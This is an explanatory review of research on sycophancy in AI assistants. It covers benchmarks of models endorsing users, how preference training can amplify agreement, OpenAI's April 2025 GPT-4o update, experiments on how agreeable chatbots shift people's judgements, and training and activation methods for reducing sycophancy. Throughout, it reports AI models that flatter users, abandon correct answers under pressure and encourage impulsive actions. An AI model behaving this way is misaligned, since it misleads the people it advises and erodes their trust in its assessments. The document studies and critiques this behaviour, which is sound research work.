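On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human figure was 0% because Cheng and colleagues selected only posts where readers had judged against the poster. They also made the models choose between two verdicts, so a model choosing at random would have sided with the poster about half the time. On its own, the 51% could therefore reflect either flattery or poor moral judgement. When the models could reply freely, they endorsed the poster slightly more often, in 56% of cases.

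A test can avoid this problem by presenting both sides of a conflict. Yang and colleagues describe one from *ELEPHANT* (2025), a related paper by Cheng and others, which gives models the same conflict from each party's point of view. A model that tells both parties they were not at fault contradicts itself, regardless of what Reddit's readers think. The models in that paper did this in 48% of cases, which is better evidence that the answer depends on who is asking.

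The verdicts have some merit as a standard. Posters tell the story from their own point of view, so readers who still decide they were wrong probably have good reason to. Cheng and colleagues also got similar results with judgements from paid online participants instead of Reddit's. But they caution that the verdicts reflect the norms of a particular community, and their participants all lived in the United States.

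Another difficulty is that the human replies to requests for advice may be more critical than a friend's would be. For all but 39 of the 3,027 requests, they came from Reddit, generally the comment with the most votes. Commenters there are anonymous, will never meet the person they criticise and may win votes by being blunt. In person, people often keep criticism to themselves, as they did in the campus study of the researcher with a mark on her face. The models were much less critical than popular Reddit commenters, but the comparison did not include friends' replies, so someone who would otherwise have asked her friends might hear no less criticism from an assistant.

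### Newer models and real conversations

Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made a broader comparison with a measure that does not depend on human verdicts. They wrote opening messages on 30 decisions, such as how much of a sum to invest in shares or share with a stranger. Each message had two versions, with the user leaning in opposite directions. Another model counted how many arguments in each reply supported the user's leaning.

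An impartial assistant would average 50% on this measure even if the arguments for one option were much stronger. If it gave every user three arguments for investing more and one for investing less, the supporting share would be 75% for a user leaning towards investing more and 25% for a user leaning towards investing less. Conlon and Schwardmann found an average share of 62% in full conversations with the standard chatbots in their experiment, which used GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Those chatbots were 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the user's leaning than when it opposed it.

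Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All 54 gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average, though for about 65% the imbalance was smaller than for the standard chatbots. A few of the earliest models were less sycophantic than later ones, but from 2024 onwards the upward trend was small and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.136). At that rate, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as a version the researchers had told to make users feel confident in their leanings.

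These results are evidence against a rapid rise in sycophancy, but they don't show that it has stopped growing. The comparison covers only first replies, mostly about money and games, so it would miss an assistant that grew more compliant as a conversation went on or more indulgent about people's private lives.

Developers' own measurements suggest improvement. OpenAI reported in GPT-5's system card, the safety document released with the model in August 2025, that the main version did nearly three times better than GPT-4o on an internal sycophancy test. But the two models had the same 91% endorsement rate in Cheng and colleagues' study. Both results can be correct, because a company can reduce the behaviour its test detects without changing how often its model objects to a user's conduct.

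Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled a million real conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. It used an automatic classifier to find those in which people asked for personal guidance, and to assess whether Claude had pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoken frankly. According to the passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the guidance conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

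The 9% is hard to compare with Cheng and colleagues' figures because Anthropic divided by all guidance conversations, including those in which the user had a sensible plan and an honest adviser would have agreed. If only a fifth of the conversations called for criticism and all the sycophancy occurred in those, Claude would have been sycophantic in 45% of them. Anthropic studied real users with real problems, but it was judging its own product. It also reports that, after it added training data on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 showed half as much sycophancy in such conversations as Opus 4.6. No independent group has published a test of that improvement, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

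### How training could reward agreement

Developers usually train an assistant in stages. They first train a base model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. They then train it on example questions with good answers (supervised fine-tuning). In the next stage, preference training, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. In the classic version, developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will like. They then adjust the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

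According to the usual explanation of sycophancy, the people who compare answers often don't know which one is right, so they judge by their own impression, like the manager in Prendergast's model of yes-men. Answers that agree with them therefore look better to them. The reward model learns this preference along with their others, and training can then amplify it.

A standard formula for reward models shows how. If *r* is the score of an answer, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

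1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

If raters choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good, the reward model will score it about 0.2 higher. Developers normally include a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the assistant's earlier behaviour. The policy that maximises reward minus this penalty multiplies the original odds of giving the agreeable answer by e^(0.2/β). An assistant that originally agreed half the time will end up agreeing 88% of the time if β is 0.1, and 98% of the time if β is 0.05. Training can therefore turn a slight preference among raters into almost constant agreement. The same process would amplify accuracy if raters reliably recognised it, so the result depends on how often they do.

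Early evidence supported this account. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested. It also found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. This showed that preference training could encourage sycophancy, but not how sycophantic the models were before that training.

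### Is preference training to blame?

Yang and colleagues tried to find out by testing three families of small models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The table shows their results, averaged over the three families.

| Measure | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
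| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Social sycophancy | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the increase in social sycophancy came during training on example answers, before preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons (three tests on three model families), by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of activity inside the models associated with agreeing with the user, and measured how strongly each set of training data produced it. Preferred answers produced it more strongly than rejected ones in all three families, as the usual explanation predicts. But the example answers produced it about as strongly as the preference data overall, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many example answers.

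These results weaken the claim that preference training is the main cause, but human preferences may still play a part. Larger assistants that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so the small models could have learned a tendency to agree that began with human raters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace this influence, and that larger models may behave differently.

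Yao and colleagues found separate origins for two kinds of sycophancy in 13 versions of open models. Every base model already gave weight to a claim in the question, and more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. The models could have learned this from ordinary text, in which people commonly defer to experts. However, base models largely kept their answers when the user objected only that she didn't think they were right, while every version with further training gave up its answers more often.

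This seems to contradict the first row of Yang and colleagues' table, where base models abandoned correct answers most often, but the two groups tested models differently. Yang and colleagues used objections that could include arguments and citations, and had another model judge the written replies. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and read the probabilities of the answers directly. Base models are not built for conversation and often reply incoherently, so their results probably depend more on the set-up than those of finished assistants do.

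### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to ChatGPT showed that later training can make a widely used assistant more sycophantic within days. OpenAI described the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released a new version of GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then had. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

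OpenAI's update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings had probably favoured agreeable replies. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it is impossible to tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

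Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision. On 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

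The trial users could report only whether they liked a reply, because they did not yet know the outcome. A cook whose assistant calls her restaurant idea brilliant may press the thumbs-up button that evening and discover the problem eight months later. Anthropic found a similar delay when it analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations. According to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, the assistant had in rare cases undermined users' ability to make their own decisions, and those users had at first rated the conversations favourably.

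## Experiments on people who take advice from agreeable AI

An overly agreeable assistant does no harm if people ignore it, and may even help them if its replies also contain something useful. Several research groups have therefore randomly assigned people to more or less agreeable assistants and compared their judgements afterwards. Some found that agreeable AI made people more sure of themselves and less willing to reconsider. But in a large study of decisions, a chatbot that favoured what people were leaning towards still moved them away from it.

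### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes adapted from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole. Readers of the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's conduct. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

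The table shows how the endorsing AI changed the ratings compared with the critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
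| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The points are more informative than the percentages, which depend on where the scale starts. If the same scale had run from 0 to 6, the 62% would have been about 89%. In the live chats, people who talked to the endorsing chatbot gave themselves an average rating of about 5.2 for being in the right, and those who talked to the critical one about 4.2. In their letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

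Warm replies and machine-like ones had about the same effect on both judgements. Participants trusted a reply more if they thought a person rather than an AI had written it, but the reply changed their judgement of the dispute about as much either way. Endorsement had a stronger effect on those who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described the endorsing AI as "objective" or "fair". An example that Stanford (2026) published with the study suggests why. A user had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed, and the model attributed this to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. The reply is easy to mistake for analysis because it doesn't compliment the user or state that they were right.

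In the imagined disputes, endorsement moved people away from the verdict of Reddit's readers, which is some reason to call the change an error. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some of the less apologetic participants may not have been in the wrong. All three experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show how the effects of endorsement and disapproval differ, but not how participants would have judged without either.

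*Science* published the study and later printed an exchange about it, which *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes at length. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned whether popular online comments are a fair standard, and warned that a less sycophantic assistant might seem less empathetic. Cheng and colleagues replied that they chose to compare AI with outsiders who had no stake in the dispute. They called it an open question whether people close to the advice seeker would differ from AI more or less than outsiders do.

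### Finding a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a task with a right answer, which was to work out a rule that sets of three numbers obeyed, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but the example also suggests narrower rules, such as numbers that go up by two. Participants made a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 then showed them another set, and after two such sets they gave their final guess. The researchers varied only the model's instructions.

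| What the AI did | Next set after the guess "goes up by two" | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random sets of even numbers | Unrelated to the guess | 29.5% |
| Contradicted the guess | For example, 2-8-14 | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking | Left to the AI | 11.8% |
| Confirmed the guess | For example, 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
| Ran the game without further instructions | Left to the AI | 5.9% |

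Unbiased examples worked about twice as well as deliberate contradiction. The percentages correspond to roughly 28 of 95 people who saw random sets and 14 of 99 who saw contradictory ones. If the two methods were equally good, a difference that large would occur only about once in a hundred experiments. One possible reason is that a contradictory set can still fit another narrow rule, which the participant can then adopt. The set 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but still rises in equal steps, while a random set such as 16-4-22 rules out both ideas. A contradicting adviser, like a flatterer, still chooses examples based on the participant's guess, whereas in Batista and Griffiths's model people learn from examples that do not depend on their guess.

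The evidence that contradiction is better than agreement is weaker. Contradiction did not help significantly more people find the rule than confirmation did (*p* = 0.14). More people found it with contradiction than with the AI without special instructions, but this difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

The effect on confidence was much clearer. Between the first guess and the last, average confidence rose by 9.5 points when the AI confirmed people's guesses and by 5.4 when it had no special instructions. It fell by 20.6 points when the AI contradicted them and by 56.8 when the sets were random. Most people who saw random sets still failed to find the rule, so they had good reason to be less sure. Those who failed after hearing only confirmation became 10.5 points more confident in a wrong answer.

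However, 16.1% of participants who saw random sets left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the AI confirmed. The confidence figures therefore compare groups that may have differed by the end. The result for how many people discovered the rule is more reliable. Even if everyone who left the random condition without a final guess had failed, about 25% would have found the rule, which is still four times the rate for the AI without special instructions. The dropout also suggests that people may abandon an adviser who keeps showing them examples they can't explain.

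Everyone in this experiment worked with an AI, so the 5.9% figure does not show that an ordinary chatbot made people worse at the task than they would have been alone.

### Opinions, self-regard and trust

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 participants, four topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first stated their position on an issue such as gun control and how certain they were of it, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to conditions. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their certainty. A disagreeable chatbot, which challenged their beliefs, reduced both.

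The sycophantic chatbots also made people more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants considered these chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. This combination is unfortunate if, as Cheng and colleagues found, advice has more influence on people who believe it is objective.

These chatbots had instructions to agree or disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on attitudes from standard models, and that the specially instructed ones shifted attitudes only in some cases. The study is therefore better evidence of how a chatbot instructed to agree could affect people than of how ordinary assistants were affecting them in 2025.

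People sometimes notice flattery and trust it less. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either came round to the participant's opinion or kept a balanced view, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Coming round to the participant's opinion made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust in it, but made the complimentary one seem less authentic and lowered trust. The compliments seem to have made people suspect that the agreement might be insincere, while agreement in a neutral tone passed for honest advice. A developer who removed only the compliments could therefore make the remaining sycophancy more persuasive.

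### Thirty decisions, with and without AI

Conlon and Schwardmann tested how AI affects decisions, with a control group that decided without it. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30. They took the set from an earlier economics study to avoid picking tasks that suited a particular result. In 24 of the 30, participants' choices could affect how much they or other people earned. For example, they decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how much to invest in a fund and how many dull counting jobs to do for pay. Other tasks were hypothetical, such as saying what they would pay for two bags of coffee.

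Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions straight away and others after spending between two and a half and four minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot was either a standard one or one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. Even with the standard chatbot, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning.

Conlon and Schwardmann then compared people who had leaned towards the higher option with people who had leaned towards the lower one. Without AI, the first group's choices were on average 1.03 standard deviations higher. If agreement pushes people further the way they are already going, a chat should widen this gap. The change in the gap is

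effect on those leaning up − effect on those leaning down = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216.

The standard chatbot moved each group about a tenth of a standard deviation towards the other and closed about a fifth of the gap. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. The clearest sign of widening came from the coffee task, where the change was borderline significant (*p* = 0.054).

On the seven tasks that had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill, the standard chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The other tasks, such as choosing how much money to send to a stranger, had no correct answer, so a narrower gap on those does not in itself mean better decisions. The chatbot also made people more certain of their choices, by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 on the rest.

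The more sycophantic chatbot raised the share of supporting arguments to 77%. The gap then narrowed by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change. The added sycophancy cancelled the effect of the standard chatbot, so participants were not immune to it. The more sycophantic version also tended to reduce errors by less, although that difference was not always significant, and it made people more certain than the standard one did. The models of flattery predict this greater certainty without greater accuracy.

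Most experts did not expect the narrowing. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the result, and 85% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic. When told to assume that it was, 82% predicted that it would widen the gap, and only 10% predicted a narrowing at least as large as the actual one. Only six predicted both that the gap would narrow and that sycophancy would work against the narrowing. The instruction to assume sycophancy may have drawn the experts' attention to its dangers, but Conlon and Schwardmann had also told them that the chatbot was similar to ChatGPT.

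The estimated narrowing was 0.13 standard deviations, rather than 0.22, in the comparison with these forecasts. The difference comes from three tasks with only two options, where the researchers used people's confidence in their choices instead of the choices themselves. Anything that makes choices more random in such tasks tends to narrow the gap, and Conlon and Schwardmann found some evidence of this. Part of the 0.22 may therefore be an artefact, but randomness cannot explain why people made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer.

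The researchers also considered whether people had reacted against the flattery. In that case the more sycophantic chatbot should have narrowed the gap more, but it did not. The effect was also no larger in tasks where people took longer to decide, which suggests that the chat did more than give them extra time to think.

Conlon and Schwardmann's preferred explanation is that the chatbot mentioned things people had overlooked. Someone who leans one way has probably thought more about the arguments on that side. Suppose there are five arguments for the cook's restaurant and five against it, and she has thought of four in favour and one against. If 62% of a chatbot's arguments are favourable, then for every five it mentions she will hear on average about 0.6 new arguments in favour and 1.5 new ones against. The biased chatbot still gives her more reason for doubt than for confidence. If 77%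 are favourable, the figures are 0.8 and 0.9, so the new arguments almost cancel out. The numbers of arguments are invented, but they show how a moderately sycophantic adviser could correct someone's judgement while a more sycophantic one would not improve it.

### Why the results differ

The choice of comparison explains much of the conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the more sycophantic of their two chatbots left people's choices about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the other did, but neither chatbot left people further apart than they would have been without AI. Without a control condition, they could have reported that sycophancy polarises decisions.

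Cheng and colleagues' results would look the same whether the endorsing AI had raised people's ratings or the critical one had lowered them. Suppose a woman rates herself 5.2 for being in the right after endorsement and 4.2 after criticism. The criticism caused the whole difference if she would have rated herself 5.2 without talking to anyone, and the endorsement caused it if she would have rated herself 4.2.

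*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,099 people that compared the effects of a sycophantic AI and a neutral one after a single conversation about conflict. The sycophantic AI did not lead people to blame the other person more or to consider that person's perspective less. This weakens the claim that endorsement alone distorts people's view of a quarrel, but the study did not measure exactly what the earlier experiments measured. Its neutral AI may also have struck some people as mildly approving, although the researchers used a second AI step to strip validating language from the replies. Cheng and Lee, who worked on the earlier experiments, also worked on this one.

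A personal stake could also matter, since admitting fault to a sister threatens a person's self-image more than revising a sales forecast does. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on decisions of that kind, but they found no significant difference between moral and other tasks. Cheng and colleagues found larger effects in imagined disputes than in people's own, possibly because participants who imagined a dispute knew only a short description and the AI's reply, while those who recalled a real one could compare the advice with their own memories. People with a personal stake may want agreement more without being easier to persuade.

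Another possibility is that AI affects what people say they believe differently from what they do when money depends on it. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants how sure they were about which side of the scale the right decision lay on. After a standard chat, the difference between the two groups shrank by only 0.05 standard deviations, which was not significant. The chats changed people's choices but did not clearly change their convictions. Measuring only convictions would therefore have missed most of the benefit, though it would not have shown the harm that Rathje and colleagues report.

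The studies agree most clearly that what the AI tells people matters more than how pleasantly it says it. Rathje and colleagues traced the effect on attitudes to presenting facts one-sidedly, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on choices better than the chatbot's general agreement did, and flattery predicted it least well. A warm tone made no significant difference to how people judged a quarrel, and participants in the number game whom the AI praised did no worse than those who used an AI with no special instructions. Cheng and colleagues also found that endorsing replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may be why those replies did harm.

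This also helps reconcile the results of the number game with those of the 30 decisions. In the game, participants could learn only from the examples, so they had no other source of information when an AI chose examples to fit their guess. In the tax task, a chatbot could flatter someone's first estimate and still explain how tax bands work.

### Which assistants people prefer

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality than the critical ones, trusted the endorsing AI slightly more, and said they were more likely to return to it. Rathje and colleagues' participants also chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. Neither finding shows whether people want flattery or only dislike opposition.

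Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 participants to have short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, without telling them which was which, and then choose one to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic AI in 54.6% of cases, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than those who chose another AI to say that theirs had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

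This preference for agreement seems to have a limit. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, although that result was not significant at the 5% level. These differences are tiny, but participants showed no sign of wanting more flattery than the standard chatbot already gave them.

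Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also tested whether people prefer more agreement than a standard model offers. They compared a standard version of GPT-5.4-mini, given no special instructions, with versions told to be mildly sycophantic, to be strongly sycophantic, or to put accuracy first and disagree respectfully where necessary. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a different answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the standard version 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

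Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. People liked the accuracy-first version least. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.8 for satisfaction and 3.7 for trust, while the standard version averaged 4.4 and 4.3. The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the standard one. The instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone more than its disagreement.

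A developer can learn little about usefulness from the low ratings. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 4% of those with the standard one. Losing confidence may be useful, but these questions had no right answers to check it against.

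Another 198 people drafted two emails, one complaining about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. An AI grader that did not know which version had helped scored the drafts from 0 to 5. The emails improved by 0.3 points on average, and their final quality did not differ significantly between the versions. People who used the sycophantic versions therefore seem to have lost little, but ordinary complaints are easy to write, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out differences of about half the average improvement.

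### Three weeks of advice

Almost all this evidence comes from conversations that lasted a few minutes. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment, in which they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

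Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one did not make people less humble about their own opinions, surer of their views or significantly more inclined to think themselves better than average. The last result contrasts with what Rathje and colleagues found after brief conversations, though they used different chatbots and measures. If each conversation had added a little to people's self-regard, three weeks of conversations should have made the effect easier to detect.

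The clearer changes concerned participants' relationships with other people. Those with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though the difference is small and the measure was exploratory. Their willingness to ask the AI for personal advice also came closer to their willingness to ask friends and family. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people expect that getting a friend, relative or partner to understand them would take more effort. It also made them more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough.

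These effects could damage judgement indirectly. In the models of spiralling belief, one impartial outside source doubled the amount of sycophancy needed to sustain a false belief. A person who stops discussing her plans with friends may lose such a source, if her friends would have been franker than the AI. However, participants with the sycophantic AI spent as much time with other people over the three weeks as those with the neutral one. The experiment did not establish whether they used that time to ask for advice.

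## Training and instructing AI assistants to disagree when they should

An AI assistant's assessment should change with the evidence the user supplies, but not with what the user hopes to hear. An assistant that rejected every plan would never flatter anyone, but it would tell both a cook and the owner of the busiest restaurant in town that their restaurants will fail, so neither could learn anything from it. The assistant should disagree when the available evidence counts against what the user claims or plans, whoever is asking.

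### Testing with paired prompts

Suppose the cook gives an assistant her business plan and asks for a score out of ten. In a new conversation, she submits the same plan but says it is a rival's, hoping for a low score. In a third, she says the plan is hers and adds that she sold far more lunches than she had forecast during a week's trial at a market stall. The table gives invented scores for four kinds of assistant.

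| Assistant | "My plan" | "A rival's plan" | "My plan", with the trial results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters the user | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Praises every plan | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Objects to every plan | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Judges the evidence | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The difference between the first two scores measures how much her hopes affect the assessment. It is 5 points for the flatterer and zero for the other three. An assistant that praises everything or objects to everything therefore passes this test, and its fault shows only in the third conversation.

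An assistant can be consistently wrong, so passing both tests does not make 5 the right score. Someone who knows the restaurant trade still has to check some of its assessments. The replies also needn't match word for word. The cook can renegotiate her own rent but not her rival's, so the advice should differ even though the assessment stays the same.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) applies the same idea to opinions. A user states one of two opposing views and asks whether the model agrees, to see whether it says yes to both. In some tests the researchers repeated each question ten times, which helps to separate real differences from chance variation. They also varied the setting, presenting the user as a casual friend in one version and asking for an expert's honest assessment in another.

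Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, asked four small open models questions with known answers, covering common misconceptions, obscure facts, claims to be checked and mathematics. When a model's first answer was right, a simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the user supplied a note supporting the right one, presented either as a reference or as the user's own opinion.

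| Model | Abandons a right answer under pressure | Corrects a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrects it when the note is the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models gave up right answers for no reason more often than they corrected wrong ones when given good reason to, although the two rates come from different questions. All four models gave the same evidence less weight when it was presented as the user's opinion. Some caution is sensible, since users misremember things. But every note in this experiment supported the right answer, so a model that believed whatever it read would have corrected every wrong answer. Ma and colleagues left false and conflicting evidence for others to study.

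### Changing the answers that training rewards

Ma and colleagues then tried to improve the models with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one over the other. Training on pairs that favoured keeping a right answer under pressure reduced the rate at which Llama 3.1 abandoned right answers on the fact-checking questions by 32.9 percentage points. But it also reduced the rate at which the model corrected wrong answers after reading a reference note, by 53.7 points.

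Training the models to accept evidence often also made them more likely to give in to pressure. On mathematics questions, Llama 3.1 corrected 15.0 percentage points more of its errors when given a reference note, but it also abandoned 11.7 points more of its right answers under pressure. Training on both sets of pairs together worked better. On obscure facts, Llama 3.1 then improved substantially on both measures and answered more questions correctly at the first attempt. However, the two abilities did not improve together in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question type.

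Qwen3 resisted pressure best before being trained to withstand it, but afterwards it abandoned right answers more often on all four types of question. Across the four models, this training changed first-attempt accuracy by anywhere from −8.5 to +7.8 points. Ma and colleagues found similar trade-offs with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone.

OpenAI changed the reward for GPT-5 by scoring replies for sycophancy and using the scores in training. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o on the company's own test but no better in Cheng and colleagues' study.

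A penalty for agreement is hard to set at the right size because a slight over-correction can lead to constant objection, through the same process that turns a slight bias towards agreement into flattery. In the earlier calculation with β at 0.1, a reward that was 0.2 too high for agreeable answers raised agreement from 50% to 88%. A penalty of 0.2 would cancel the error exactly, but a penalty of 0.4 would make the assistant agree only 12% of the time when the two answers were equally good.

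Developers may also need to address sycophancy before preference training. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in their three model families was already present by that stage, so they recommend starting with how developers choose the base model's training text and the example answers used in fine-tuning. This might avoid training a habit into a model and then training it out, but they did not test this approach.

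### Training on pairs of prompts

Developers can also turn the paired test into a training method. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, did this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller Gemma models. They asked each model a question and recorded its answer. They then added a remark in which the user favoured a wrong option, and trained the model to still give its recorded answer. Because the training used each model's own answers, nobody had to write any.

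The trained models adopted users' wrong suggestions less often, with no loss of accuracy on a general-knowledge test. The two largest Gemma models improved their scores on that test by about two standard errors. Training on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave worse results in nearly every comparison. Direct preference optimisation worked very well on the smallest model but was the least effective method on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a method that works on a small research model may fail on a commercial one.

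These scores would not show whether a model had over-corrected by learning to avoid any option the user favoured. The user's suggestion was always wrong in both the training and the sycophancy test, so such a model would do perfectly on that test. The general-knowledge test contained no suggestions, so it would not expose the problem either. The model would disagree with the cook even when she was right. Detecting this requires a matching set of questions in which the user suggests the correct answer or offers evidence for it. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much information, and that their tests were not exhaustive. Multiple-choice questions also don't measure whether a model has become less warm.

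The method can only copy the model's behaviour on the plain question. If the model already scores the cook's plan too high when nobody has said whose it is, training will make it give everyone that same score.

### Altering a model's internal activity

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity while it reads a message. Irpan and colleagues recorded a small Gemma model's activity as it read a question alone, then inserted that activity as the model read the same question with a user's wrong suggestion. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. An assistant can't use this method in practice because it would need a copy of every question without the user's suggestion. When the researchers instead trained the model to produce similar activity by itself, it avoided the suggested answer 64% of the time. On the larger models, this training did about as well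 as training on the answers.

Gabriel Perin, a graduate student at the University of São Paulo, worked with researchers from Google and Google DeepMind on Training-Free Task Vectors, a method that finds patterns inside a model associated with an unwanted behaviour and weakens them without further training. According to Gazzetta's *Μεταπτυχιακός φοιτητής βρήκε τρόπο να περιορίσει τα ψέματα και την κολακεία*, it cut the sycophancy score of a version of Llama 3.1 from 92 to 15 on a scale of 100. The score for harmful answers fell further, from 95 to below 1. The models' general knowledge and mathematical ability remained largely stable, but weakening the patterns too much can make answers incoherent. The tests covered two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial assistants. Stable general knowledge also doesn't show that a model still accepts valid corrections.

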